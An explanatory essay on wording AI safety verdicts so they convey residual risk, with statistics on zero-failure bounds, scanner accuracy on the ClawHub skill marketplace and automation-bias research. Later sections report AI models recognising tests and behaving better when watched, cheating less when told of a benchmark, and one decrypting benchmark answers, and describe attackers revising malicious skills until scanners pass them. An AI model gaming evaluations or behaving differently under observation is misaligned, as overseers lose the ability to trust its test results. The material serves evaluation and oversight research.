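# How safety verdicts on AI systems should communicate residual risk

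## What a safety verdict says and what risk it leaves

A safety verdict is the summary conclusion of a safety assessment, as presented to the decision makers who act on it. A decision maker may be a user about to install an add-on, a company choosing a model, a board approving a launch or a regulator. Developers, outside testers and software marketplaces all assess AI systems, but most people who depend on those assessments see only the verdict, which may be a "pass", a score, a tier such as "low", or a short account of what the testers examined. Few decision makers could repeat the tests, so what they believe about the system depends largely on how the verdict is worded.

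Even a good result leaves some risk. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the US standards institute's framework for managing AI risk, adopts the international definition of residual risk as "risk remaining after risk treatment". The chapter's reasons for documenting this risk are that the provider has to think through what deployment could do and end users learn what could go wrong for them.

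An older definition from aviation suits the reader of a verdict better because it includes risk that nobody found. The glossary of the *System Safety Handbook* from the FAA (2000), the US aviation regulator, defines residual risk as acceptable risk plus unidentified risk, both of which the user bears. Acceptable risk is risk that engineers found and managers chose to leave in place. Some unidentified risk is discovered when something goes wrong, and some is never discovered.

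For AI systems, it helps to split unidentified risk by whether the tests could have revealed it. Residual risk then has three parts: problems that assessors found and someone accepted, problems that the tests could have revealed but missed, and problems that the tests could not have revealed.

People can at least argue about accepted problems, because somebody knows about them and has decided to accept them. For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act allows this only if providers reduce the residual risk of each hazard, and of the system as a whole, to an acceptable level, according to the European Commission's *Article 9* page. Providers must consider known and reasonably foreseeable risks, and add any others that data from actual use reveal.

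Some of the remaining risk comes from problems that the method could have found but missed, such as an attack that would have worked on the next attempt or a malicious file that no antivirus engine happened to recognise. More testing of the same kind reduces this risk, and statistical methods can often put an upper limit on it.

Running more of the same tests won't reveal problems that those tests don't cover. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) examines the security scanners on ClawHub, a marketplace for "skills". A skill is a bundle of instructions, sometimes with code, that shows an AI agent how to do a task. The study distinguishes between the bundle itself, the tools it directs the agent to use, and what the agent does when it runs the skill. None of ClawHub's three scanners fully observes the running agent, so a skill that misbehaves only at that point could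 pass any number of repeat scans with no sign of the problem in the results.

### Four documents that carry verdicts

Security scanners produce the shortest verdicts. On ClawHub, VirusTotal checks a skill's files against roughly seventy antivirus engines, a second tool searches code and text for risky patterns, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector analyses the skill's instructions and the powers it requests. A language model then combines the results with other information about the skill and issues a one-word verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious. No person writes the verdict, and another program is often the first to act on it. OpenClaw, the project behind ClawHub, announced an arrangement with VirusTotal under which the marketplace automatically approves skills that VirusTotal's AI analysis rates benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. Users then decide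 whether to install the skills that aren't blocked, and the announcement includes a reminder that "a clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe". One listing by ClawHub (2026) has "Pass" at the top and, further down, several advisory notes and a statement that the marketplace's own review never ran the skill.

A red-team report records an attempt to make a system misbehave. NIST's glossary entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming* describes the practice as structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities, often in a controlled environment and together with the developer. The writers may be employees, outside experts or, in organised challenges, members of the public. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), for example, comes from a Microsoft team that tests the company's own products. The main readers are the people who decide on release, and *Reality Check* (2025)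 lists "go/no-go decisions" on deployment among the uses of red-teaming. The usual verdict is a count or an attack success rate, which is the share of either attempts or targets for which the system produced the forbidden behaviour. The two versions of the rate can differ widely for the same system, and no shared rule requires teams to say which one they used. According to earlier work cited in *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red-teaming inside companies, the lack of guidelines and reporting standards undermines the practice.

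Developers write model cards as structured descriptions of their models, typically for other developers who want to build on them. Researchers at Google proposed the format in 2019, with headings such as intended use and ethical considerations. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten cards with published guidelines on AI ethics. Earlier studies had praised five of the cards, and the other five belonged to models then popular on the sharing platform Hugging Face. All ten described the quality of training or evaluation, six included some assessment of the risks of using the model, and none explained the model's defences against outside attackers. The sample is small, but the gap on security is more striking because half of the cards had already been praised. The makers of the most capable models publish longer, related documents. System cards cover a whole product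 and its safety tests, and in company risk reports a developer argues how much danger its models pose. Customers, boards and regulators read these too, and the verdict is often a severity tier, an ordered category such as "very low", "low" or "high".

In a third-party audit, someone other than the developer draws the conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit of a leading AI company as rigorous outside verification of its safety and security claims, plus evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. Much of this is still a proposal. Brundage and colleagues want each audit to state an assurance level, which is a degree of confidence based on the auditors' access and work, and they place the best current practice on the lowest of their four levels. Boards and executives would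 get the full report, while investors, insurers, customers and the public might get a summary or a redacted version, so people relying on the same audit could be reading quite different texts. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to carry validity conditions, which are facts that must stay true for the verdict to keep applying, such as the model version tested. They warn that without these conditions, a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

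### One test, written four ways

In an invented example, an outside team tests an AI agent, a system that can answer in text and take actions such as sending email or running code. The team has two weeks of access through the API, which customers' software uses to send the agent messages and receive replies. The testers make 300 attempts to get a harmful completion, meaning a reply whose content the developer forbids. Each attempt is a single message in English with no follow-up, and all 300 fail.

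The team could report this in any of the four formats.

| The verdict | What a reader can infer | What a reader cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| "Pass" | Someone ran a check and the agent met the standard | What the standard was, how many attempts there were, and of what kind |
| "0 of 300" | How many attempts there were, and that none succeeded | Whether those attempts resembled the ones the agent will meet in use |
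| "Low risk" | Someone judged the danger to be small | Where "low" ends, and what evidence supports the judgement |
| "300 single-turn attempts in English, over two weeks of API access, produced no harmful completion. We did not test other languages, longer conversations or actions taken with tools." | Which uses the result bears on, and where it stops | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable for the reader's own purpose |

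Suppose a bank wants the agent to serve Spanish-speaking customers and move money between their accounts. A verdict of "pass" gives the bank no reason to hesitate. From "0 of 300", a numerate employee could work out that the true success rate might still be as high as about 1%. But that figure applies only to attempts like the testers', and the bank's customers will write in Spanish, over many messages, to an agent with access to their accounts.

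"Low risk" goes furthest beyond what the test showed. NIST's framework treats risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how much harm it would do. The 300 attempts are evidence about likelihood for one kind of attack, but not about the size of the harm, which depends on what the bank lets the agent do. Whoever wrote "low" had to make assumptions about that harm. They may have been good assumptions, but the bank can't check them because they aren't given with the tier.

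The last row of the table is a coverage statement, which sets out what the testers did, how, for how long and with what access, and what they left out. The bank can see from it that its own case is almost entirely untested. There is reason to take those omissions seriously. *Reality Check* points to multi-turn attacks that expose weaknesses which appear only after repeated interaction. Koc and colleagues cite evidence that an agent whose text looks safe may still make unsafe tool calls, and the testers examined only text in their 300 attempts.

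The coverage statement also has drawbacks. It is the longest of the four, and a hurried user may skip it. It leaves the decision to the reader, which suits a bank with a security department better than someone installing a calendar add-on. It also doesn't list every risk. The testers may have failed to recognise that one of the 300 replies was harmful, and a sentence about languages and tools would not reveal that.

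### Misses, reliance and over-trust

That unrecognised reply would be a miss, or false negative, which is a real problem that an assessment fails to flag. An assessment's sensitivity is the share of real problems it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless cases it doesn't flag.

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports a laboratory experiment that gives values for these terms. Sixty students acted as quality inspectors, accepting or rejecting items on a screen with the help of a light that turned red for a suspected defect and green otherwise. The better of two lights turned red for 87% of defective items (its sensitivity) and green for 87% of intact ones (its specificity). (Douer and Meyer use "sensitivity" for a different measure, the overall ability to tell the two kinds of item apart.) Since 40% of all items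 were defective, about 9% of the items given a green light were defective. With the weaker light, which had a sensitivity and specificity of 69%, the figure was 23%, even though the green light looked the same.

The designers of that experiment knew the error rates because they had set them, but readers of AI safety verdicts seldom know how often those verdicts are wrong. Koc and colleagues treat the accuracy of each of ClawHub's scanners as unknown.

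Research on automation distinguishes two ways people respond to a test. Compliance is acting on a warning, and reliance is taking no precaution because no warning came. Douer and Meyer describe the two as somewhat independent. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, a review of the field by Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), reports that false alarms reduce compliance because people start to verify each alarm before they respond. It also reports that frequent misses reduce reliance because people go back to watching for problems themselves.

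*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) found that SkillSpector, under its own scoring policy, recommends against installing up to 45.8% of the skills analysed from the ClawHub marketplace. If users see warnings on nearly half of the skills, they may well stop heeding them, which would be a failure of compliance. A user who never checks the permissions a skill requests because it is marked "clean" is relying on the verdict.

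Over-trust means relying on a passing result more than its evidence supports. A passing result is any outcome that reports no disqualifying problem. It gives readers no warning to comply with, only a choice between taking precautions and dropping them, so better warnings alone will not prevent over-trust. Over-trust is also hard to notice. People discover a false alarm as soon as they investigate it, but a miss may stay hidden until harm occurs, or permanently. The experience that would teach people to rely less on passing results therefore comes late, if at all. A long run of uneventful passes can meanwhile lead to automation complacency, in which people check a system less because they have come to expect it to be right. An explicit all-clear can cause errors even when people can see the material for themselves. In *The message matters*, participants searching mammograms missed more cancers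 when a computer aid displayed "No Recall".

Trust can still be reasonable. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) uses the established term "calibrated trust" for confidence that matches what a system can and cannot do. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) takes a stricter condition from automation research, that trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Under that condition, if the bank deploys the agent because of the "pass", it has over-trusted the result even if nothing bad happens, because it would also have deployed a dangerous agent that had passed the same 300 attempts.

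Needless distrust also does harm. *How Much Trust is Enough* (2026) notes that too little trust can lead people to abandon a useful technology, just as too much can lead them to misuse one. In Douer and Meyer's experiment, the students who were poor at spotting defects kept overruling the better light, and did worse than if they had always followed it. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* reports that most studies find people underuse alarm systems, often so much that person and system together perform worse than the system alone. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people do depend more on automation as it becomes more reliable, but by less than the improvement warrants.

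How far that carries over to safety verdicts is uncertain. In Douer and Meyer's study, two in five items were defective, and the students learned after every choice whether they had been right. The bank would make one decision about the agent, without such feedback. Still, the findings count against the easy remedy of making every verdict sound alarming. A bank that rejected a well-tested agent because its coverage statement listed some omissions, and kept a worse system that nobody had tested, would be no safer.

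## Calculating the risk that remains after a passing result

Before wording a passing result, a writer can calculate how much risk remains. Two calculations cover most cases. For a system that passed a series of trials, like the agent in the bank example, the writer can put an upper bound on the failure rate. For one item among many, like a skill that a scanner has labelled "clean", the writer can estimate the chance that the item is still bad. The arithmetic is simple, but both calculations rest on assumptions that tests of AI systems often violate.

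### No failures in 300 attempts

Suppose the agent fails on some fixed share *p* of attempts, and the outcome of one attempt has no bearing on the next. The chance of getting through one attempt without a failure is 1 − *p*, so the chance of getting through *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The larger *p* is, the more surprising a clean run becomes. By convention, testers rule out any *p* so large that a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. The upper bound is therefore the value of *p* at which

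(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 attempts, the bound is 1%. As a check, an agent that failed 1% of the time would still pass all 300 attempts in about 4.9% of tests.

If the bank's customers use the agent 10,000 times a day, in ways that resemble the test, a 1% failure rate means 100 failures a day. The clean result is compatible with any number from zero to about 100. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the testers would need 30,000 attempts without a failure.

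The 95% means that testers who apply the rule repeatedly will set the bound too low at most 5% of the time. The probability that this particular agent fails less than 1% of the time may not be 95%, because it also depends on what the reader believed before the test.

Writers should name the kind of bound they use, because two reports with identical results could otherwise appear to disagree. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) use the Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact method that divides the 5% between a lower and an upper bound. With no failures, the upper bound becomes about 3.7/*n*, or 1.2% for the 300 attempts. The bank would hardly care about the difference.

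The error bar most often reported with a benchmark score is useless when a test finds no failures. Its formula is the square root of *r*(1 − *r*)/*n*, where *r* is the observed failure rate and *n* is the number of test items, so when *r* is zero the error bar is zero too. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tried this method on simulated test sets whose true rates they knew. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the test's own results, also fell short. They too shrink to zero width when there are no failures, because any resample of 300 passes is another 300 passes. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports that most bootstrap variants still failed at around 50 items.

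Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, and consider the Clopper-Pearson interval wider than necessary. For 0 failures in 300 trials, the upper end of all three is 1.2% or 1.3%, so reporting an interval matters much more than which of the three is used.

Some reports on leading models give zero failures without an upper bound on the rate. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, mention a version of OpenAI's o4-mini that showed no instance of one misbehaviour in 2,800 runs, and a system card for GPT-6 Astra that gives a rate of 0.0%. By the rule of three, the o4-mini result is compatible with a rate as high as about 1 in 900. A reader would need the number of samples to work out a bound for the GPT-6 Astra result.

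### A clean label on one item

Someone deciding whether to install a skill that passed a scan wants to know how likely it is to be bad. That probability depends on the scanner's sensitivity and specificity and on the base rate, which is the share of all scanned skills that are bad.

If 100 of 1,000 skills are bad, a scanner with 90% specificity labels 810 of the 900 harmless ones clean. If its sensitivity is 60%, it catches 60 of the bad skills and labels the other 40 clean. A user who picks at random from the 850 skills labeled clean then has about a 4.7% chance of getting a bad one. If the sensitivity is only 20%, 80 bad skills are labeled clean, and the chance is 80 in 890, or about 9%. The risk before scanning was 10%, so a clean label from a scanner with 20% sensitivity barely reduces it.

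The general form is Bayes' rule. With *b* for the base rate, the chance that an item is bad after a clean verdict is

*b* × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ [*b* × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − *b*) × specificity]

The same formula gives the 9% and 23% for the green lights in Douer and Meyer's inspection experiment. The two sensitivities in the worked example are realistic. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports sensitivities from about 22% to 61% for ClawHub's three scanners.

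The next table keeps the specificity at 90% and changes the other two numbers.

| Share of items that are bad | Still bad after "clean", sensitivity 20% | Sensitivity 60% | Sensitivity 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 9.0% | 4.7% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 27.6% | 16.0% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 47.1% | 30.8% | 10.0% |

An item passed by the worst scanner on a marketplace where 1% of items are bad is less likely to be bad than one passed by the best scanner where 10% are bad. Users therefore need marketplaces to publish an estimate of the base rate of bad items along with their scanner's accuracy. To make the estimate, people have to decide what counts as "bad" and carefully review a random sample of items, including some that the scanner passed. Malicious skills are far rarer than skills that merely handle a password carelessly, so the definition determines which row of the table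 applies.

The risk also grows with the number of items. A user who installs 20 skills rated clean, each with a 4.7% chance of being bad, has about a 62% chance of installing at least one bad skill, if the risks are independent.

### Estimating failures too rare to see

Thirty thousand attempts may be practical when a program can run and grade them, but not when each attempt takes an expert an hour. Several research groups have looked for less laborious ways to estimate rare failures. Their methods rely on the partial randomness in how a language model generates words. The same request may produce hundreds of refusals and then a harmful answer, so a request that has produced only refusals can still have a measurable probability of failure.

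*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimated that probability for each query in a test set of requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances, then looked only at the ten riskiest. It converted each probability *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*). Among the riskiest queries, the score rises in roughly a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries, and the paper extended that line to much larger numbers of queries. When it used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to help with planning but still loose, since for the bank a factor of ten separates 10 failures a day from 100. About a third of the forecasts for the single riskiest query were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

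Another approach is to make failures more common during testing. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, then collect its harmful answers. They give each answer less weight the more likely the unsafe version was to produce it than the original. For example, an answer that is a thousand times more likely from the unsafe version counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, the method could estimate failure probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples with no failures give an upper bound on the failure probability of only 0.6%.

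Reichherzer and colleagues estimate how often a failure still occurs after training has made it rare. In their main example, a small model, Qwen3-8B, was trained to write code that compares secret tokens without leaking information through timing. Two thousand runs per model typically turned up no failures either before or after this training, so they could not show whether it had helped. Settling the question by counting failures took a few hundred thousand runs. The authors' method needs far fewer. It reverses the training's effect on the model's word probabilities and continues in the same direction past the original model until failures are common enough to count. It then extrapolates back to the trained model. From batches of about 1,000 labelled runs, 37 of 41 estimates fell within a factor of three of the directly counted rate, and one of the other four was about eight times too low.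 All of this evidence comes from one small model writing short pieces of code.

Nazeri and colleagues instead calculate a guaranteed minimum for the risk. They search for harmful answers that a model could give to one fixed prompt and add up the exact probabilities of those they find. This total can't exceed the true probability of harm. A developer with such a figure couldn't describe the risk as zero, however many harmless samples it had.

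Most of these methods need more access than outside testers usually get. Angell and colleagues need the model's weights, and Reichherzer and colleagues need word probabilities from the model before and after training. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids training a second model but still uses the internal representations of the first. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) covers agentic models, which are closer to what the bank would use. The team in the example had only an API, so it could do little more than repeat its queries and apply the rule of three. A developer testing its own model has more access, so it has less reason to report a bare zero.

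### Errors that a writer can correct in the number

The rule of three assumes independent attempts and a grader who recognises every failure. When either assumption fails, the writer can often adjust the bound.

Testers seldom invent 300 separate attacks. Suppose they had ten ideas and wrote each one 30 ways. If all versions of an idea always succeeded or failed together, the test would amount to ten independent attempts, and the upper bound would be 26%. Real rewordings don't always succeed or fail together. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful questions without trying to break the safeguards. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the most effective of 25 rewordings raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in eight million to 28%. The true bound for the ten ideas therefore lies between 1% and 26%. Bowyer and colleagues compared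 several methods on grouped questions, and only a Bayesian one that modelled the groups gave accurate intervals at every sample size. A writer who can't run that analysis can at least report the number of distinct ideas along with the number of attempts.

That example also shows why the writer must say what varied between attempts. Three hundred answers to one prompt put a bound on the risk from that prompt only, while one answer to each of 300 prompts puts a bound on the average risk across prompts of that kind, some of which may be far riskier.

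If the grader recognises only a share *s* of harmful replies, the bound rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*n* × *s*). For the 300 attempts, a grader that recognises 60% of failures gives a bound of 1.7%, and one that recognises 20% gives a bound of 5%. To estimate *s*, people have to regrade a sample of replies, including some that the grader passed, and the resulting estimate is itself uncertain. According to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, researchers who subtract an AI grader's average error and then treat all its scores as if people had given them report much more confidence than their data supports.

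### Conditions that a writer can only describe

No similar correction exists for attackers who choose their inputs, because they discard whatever fails and share whatever works. Through repetition alone, Angell and colleagues raised the share of harmful queries that got a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B from 1.6% with one try each to 74% with 10,000. For deliberate misuse, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, proposes measuring how much effort attackers need to get past the safeguards. Developers would feed that estimate into a model of how far the effort deters real misuse, and keep measuring after release as new attacks appear. The result is a number that depends on assumptions about who the attackers are and how hard they will try, and the verdict has to state those assumptions.

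Attackers can also undermine the Bayes calculation by running the scanner before they publish a skill and revising the skill until it passes. The scanner's sensitivity for those skills is close to zero, regardless of the sensitivity measured in a study.

A model can also pass because its testers did a poor job of drawing out its abilities. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all tie deployment decisions to thresholds informed by evaluations, including tests for dangerous capabilities. If the testers write poor instructions or withhold useful tools, zero successes shows only what those testers could get the model to do. More attempts of the same kind would tighten the bound on their success rate without showing what the model could do with better instructions and tools.

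Models that recognise tests are a harder problem. Suppose the agent recognised half of the 300 attempts and behaved unusually well in them. At most 150 attempts would then be evidence about its ordinary behaviour, and the bound would be 2%. If it recognised all 300, there would be no bound. The correction is easy if we know how many attempts the model recognised, but nobody can yet measure that reliably. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI's tests of two Claude models. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the earlier Opus 4.5. Yet it mentioned being tested, unprompted, in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%, so a report that counted only unprompted mentions would have shown an improvement.

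Donnelly and colleagues then trained a model to add a "§" to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning this in its written reasoning. This labelled each answer, and they checked whether three families of methods for reading a model's internal activity could predict the label. None predicted it reliably, even though the model was responding to fairly obvious cues.

Researchers also disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, as *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that the behaviour of open-weight reasoning models on benchmarks changed little when the models stated that they were being tested. Schoen and colleagues found that reasoning about a test made models less likely to act covertly, and Aranguri and Bloom found that it raised refusal rates in the model Kimi K2.5. OpenAI believes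 that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

The newest models give more cause for concern, though the evidence is thin. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covered a single task, and peralice calls the result very tentative. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes the system card for a related model, Mythos 5.2, in which Anthropic's automated audit linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. cheema objects that the card gives almost no estimate of how those choices changed, or in which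 direction. Without that estimate, readers can't adjust the safety results for the effect of test awareness.

Recognition can also distort a capability score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted the answers. For now, a writer can only report whether the testers looked for recognition, how they looked and what they found.

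Deployment can also change after the test. Jones and colleagues assume that later queries will resemble the test queries, and acknowledge that users may put a model to new uses. Even a single setting can matter, such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. In an example from Nazeri and colleagues, a model gave no harmful answers to one prompt at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0. The bank's planned use differs from the test by much more than a single setting, and no statistical bound from the original 300 attempts applies to it.

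### Does an upper bound alarm people needlessly?

"Up to 100 failures a day" sounds frightening when a system hasn't failed once. The bound depends entirely on the size of the test. After 300 clean attempts, a perfect agent would get a bound of 1%. An agent that fails once in 500 uses would, more often than not, get the same bound from 300 attempts. Readers who mistake the bound for a forecast may reject a good system. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) mentions other problems with overestimates, namely false alarms and misdirected auditing effort, and contrasts them with the real failures that underestimates can miss.

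These are good reasons not to print the bound alone. A writer can give the observed result first and add a central estimate. If every failure rate seemed equally likely before the test, 300 trials without a failure give an expected failure rate of 1 in 302, or about 33 failures in 10,000 uses. This estimate is probably still too high for a model trained to refuse, because few people would have thought a 50% failure rate as likely as a 0.5% one. The writer should state the starting assumption behind the estimate.

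Leaving the bound out would be worse, because zero failures in 30 attempts would look as reassuring as zero in 3,000, even though the first result is compatible with a failure rate of almost 10% and the second with only 0.1%. Having to report the bound also gives developers a reason to test more, since that is the only honest way to lower it.

Whether the reader should be alarmed depends on how much harm each failure would do. The bank could probably tolerate 100 rude replies a day, but not 100 unauthorised transfers. For transfers, the bound shows that 300 attempts are too few, and the bank can pay for more testing or have an employee approve each transfer.

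## How people act on an all-clear signal

The bank could have an employee approve each transfer, but that safeguard works only if the employee keeps reading the requests after hundreds of harmless ones. Psychologists have studied similar situations for decades, measuring what people stop doing once they get an all-clear signal. In a typical experiment, pilots or students do several tasks at once while a computer monitors some of the instruments for them and occasionally makes a mistake. The computer's silence or green light is the all-clear signal, much like a passing result.

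### Why people stop checking

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided the first experimental evidence that automation complacency makes people perform worse. Volunteers did several tasks in a simulated flight while a computer monitored the aircraft's systems. The computer's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, those with constant reliability were much worse than the others at noticing the computer's failures. When monitoring was the only task, people noticed failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied.

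People therefore stop checking a system with a good record only when they also have something else to do. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. People shift their attention to the manual tasks and give the automated one whatever is left. Both experts and novices do this, and simple practice doesn't stop it.

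The review applies the same account to automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation, or the lack of one, instead of looking at other evidence. This bias leads to omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the automated aid didn't flag it, and commission errors, in which they follow the aid's advice even though other evidence shows it is wrong.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes an experiment in which eighty students flew a basic flight simulator, half of them with a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. All the students could also see the instruments, which were always right. The students with the computer did worse than those who had only the instruments. They missed events when the computer gave no prompt, and they followed recommendations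 that the instruments contradicted. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that their response rates were far below those of the unaided students.

Over-trust in a passing result is closer to an omission error. A buyer may have complaints on file from a pilot project that point to a problem with an AI agent, but a "pass" gives nobody a reason to read them.

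Some of this reduced checking is sensible. If a computer catches nearly every failure, someone who checks it less may be using their time well, because double-checking takes time from other work. Whether they check too little depends on how often the computer misses a failure and how much harm a miss would do. This defence applies less well to the students in Skitka and colleagues' experiment, because the aid made them worse at the task it was meant to help with.

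### How an aid's errors change what people do

If people relax while an aid seems to work, its errors should make them more careful. Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is taking no precautions when it doesn't. If users were perfectly rational, false alarms would reduce only their compliance, and misses only their reliance.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested how people use alarms that are sometimes wrong. While using a joystick to keep a drifting target in place, 32 students watched a deliberately hard-to-read gauge and pressed a key when its value left a safe range, which happened in half of the 80 trials. One group had no alarm, and another had an alarm that was always right. The other two groups had alarms that were wrong in 32 trials, and the researchers told them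 in advance which kind of error to expect. After every trial, the screen flashed green or red to show whether the student had answered correctly.

| Group | The alarm's record | Average time to respond to a real failure when the alarm sounded | Share of the alarm's errors that students went along with |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | None | 0.91 seconds (same trials, without an alarm) | None to accept |
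| Perfect alarm | 40 true alarms, no errors | 0.41 seconds | None to accept |
| Many false alarms | 40 true alarms, 32 false alarms | 1.69 seconds | 35% |
| Many misses | 8 true alarms, 32 misses | 0.37 seconds | 5% |

Students whose alarm missed most failures still reacted at once when it did sound. Students who heard many false alarms took longer to react to a real failure than students with no alarm, probably because they checked the gauge before believing the alarm.

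False alarms also made students rely less on the alarm's silence. The alarm in the false-alarm group never missed a failure, so the students could safely have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded, but they kept looking at it and their joystick tracking suffered. Their average tracking error was 243, compared with roughly 100 to 130 for students with a perfect alarm or none. The group with many misses averaged 182, and the difference between 182 and 243 could be chance, since each group had only about eight students.

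Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to distrust the whole system. A later experiment with 60 students casts some doubt on this. Every trial had a visible red or green signal and immediate feedback, so misses were as easy to notice as false alarms. Yet false alarms still affected how students responded to both signals, while misses affected their response to only one. When a quarter of the red signals were wrong, students barely relied on the green ones, although 90% of those were right. They may have been more afraid of overlooking a problem than of reporting one that wasn't there.

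If a scanner warns too often, users could also lose trust in its "clean" label. When a scanner flags nearly half of all skills, some users might inspect the ones labeled clean more closely, and others might ignore the scanner altogether. A scanner that seldom warns and misses most bad skills is more likely to gain undeserved trust, because its users would rarely notice false alarms or missed bad skills.

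The students with the miss-prone alarm caught 95% of the failures it missed, so they did not over-trust it. The alarm caught only one failure in five, about the same share as the weakest scanner in Xiong and Zhang's study of ClawHub. But the students knew it would miss some failures, had the gauge in front of them, and learned the result of every trial. Someone installing a skill with a clean label usually has none of those advantages.

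### When relying on an aid is worse than working alone

How much over-trust costs depends on what people could have found out for themselves. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculate this with d′ ("d-prime"), a standard measure of how well someone can tell problems from harmless cases. A d′ of zero is no better than guessing. Suppose a person has a d′ of *H*, an aid that gives only yes-or-no signals has a d′ of *A*, and the person combines the two sources in the best possible way. Together they then reach a d′ of about

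√(*H*² + *A*² − 0.3*HA*)

If a person and an aid both have a d′ of 1, together they reach 1.3. If the aid's d′ is only 0.5, they reach about 1.08. If it is 2, they reach 2.06, so the person adds almost nothing.

Those figures are upper limits. When people give an aid too much weight, their performance moves towards the aid's own d′, so a capable inspector who over-trusts a weak aid can do worse than with no aid. Giving a weak aid too little weight does hardly any harm. The calculation also assumes that the person and the aid use separate information, so a buyer who repeats the testers' own prompts would gain less than the formula predicts.

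In most of the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review, people gave aids too little weight, as the students in Douer and Meyer's inspection task did. In one exception, participants had to detect a sound, with a light to help them. When the light was a very good guide, they seemed to pay less attention to the sound, even though the sound alone would have been an even better guide.

The bank's security department, which can test the agent itself, should therefore give very little weight to a "pass" from a superficial test. For a customer who can't inspect the agent at all, *H* is zero and the formula gives *A*, so the customer can't separate good agents from bad ones any better than the verdict does. The customer can still over-trust the verdict by giving the agent more permissions than the test justified or by no longer checking account statements.

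### Binary alarms and graded alarms

Many safety verdicts have more than two levels. ClawHub has "suspicious" between "clean" and "malicious", and risk reports use severity tiers. The nearest equivalent in alarm research is the "likelihood alarm", which might show red for a probable fault and amber for a possible one.

*Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) compared the two types in a simulated chemical plant. Sixty people worked out orders for chemicals while an alarm system assessed a container of the finished product every eight seconds. They lost points for repairing a good container or leaving a faulty one alone. Half had a system with only red and green lights. The other half had a system that gave the same number of alerts but split them into 16 red alarms and 52 amber warnings per 100 containers. Fourteen of the 16 red alarms were correct.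 Half the people in each group could also open a picture that showed for certain whether a container was faulty.

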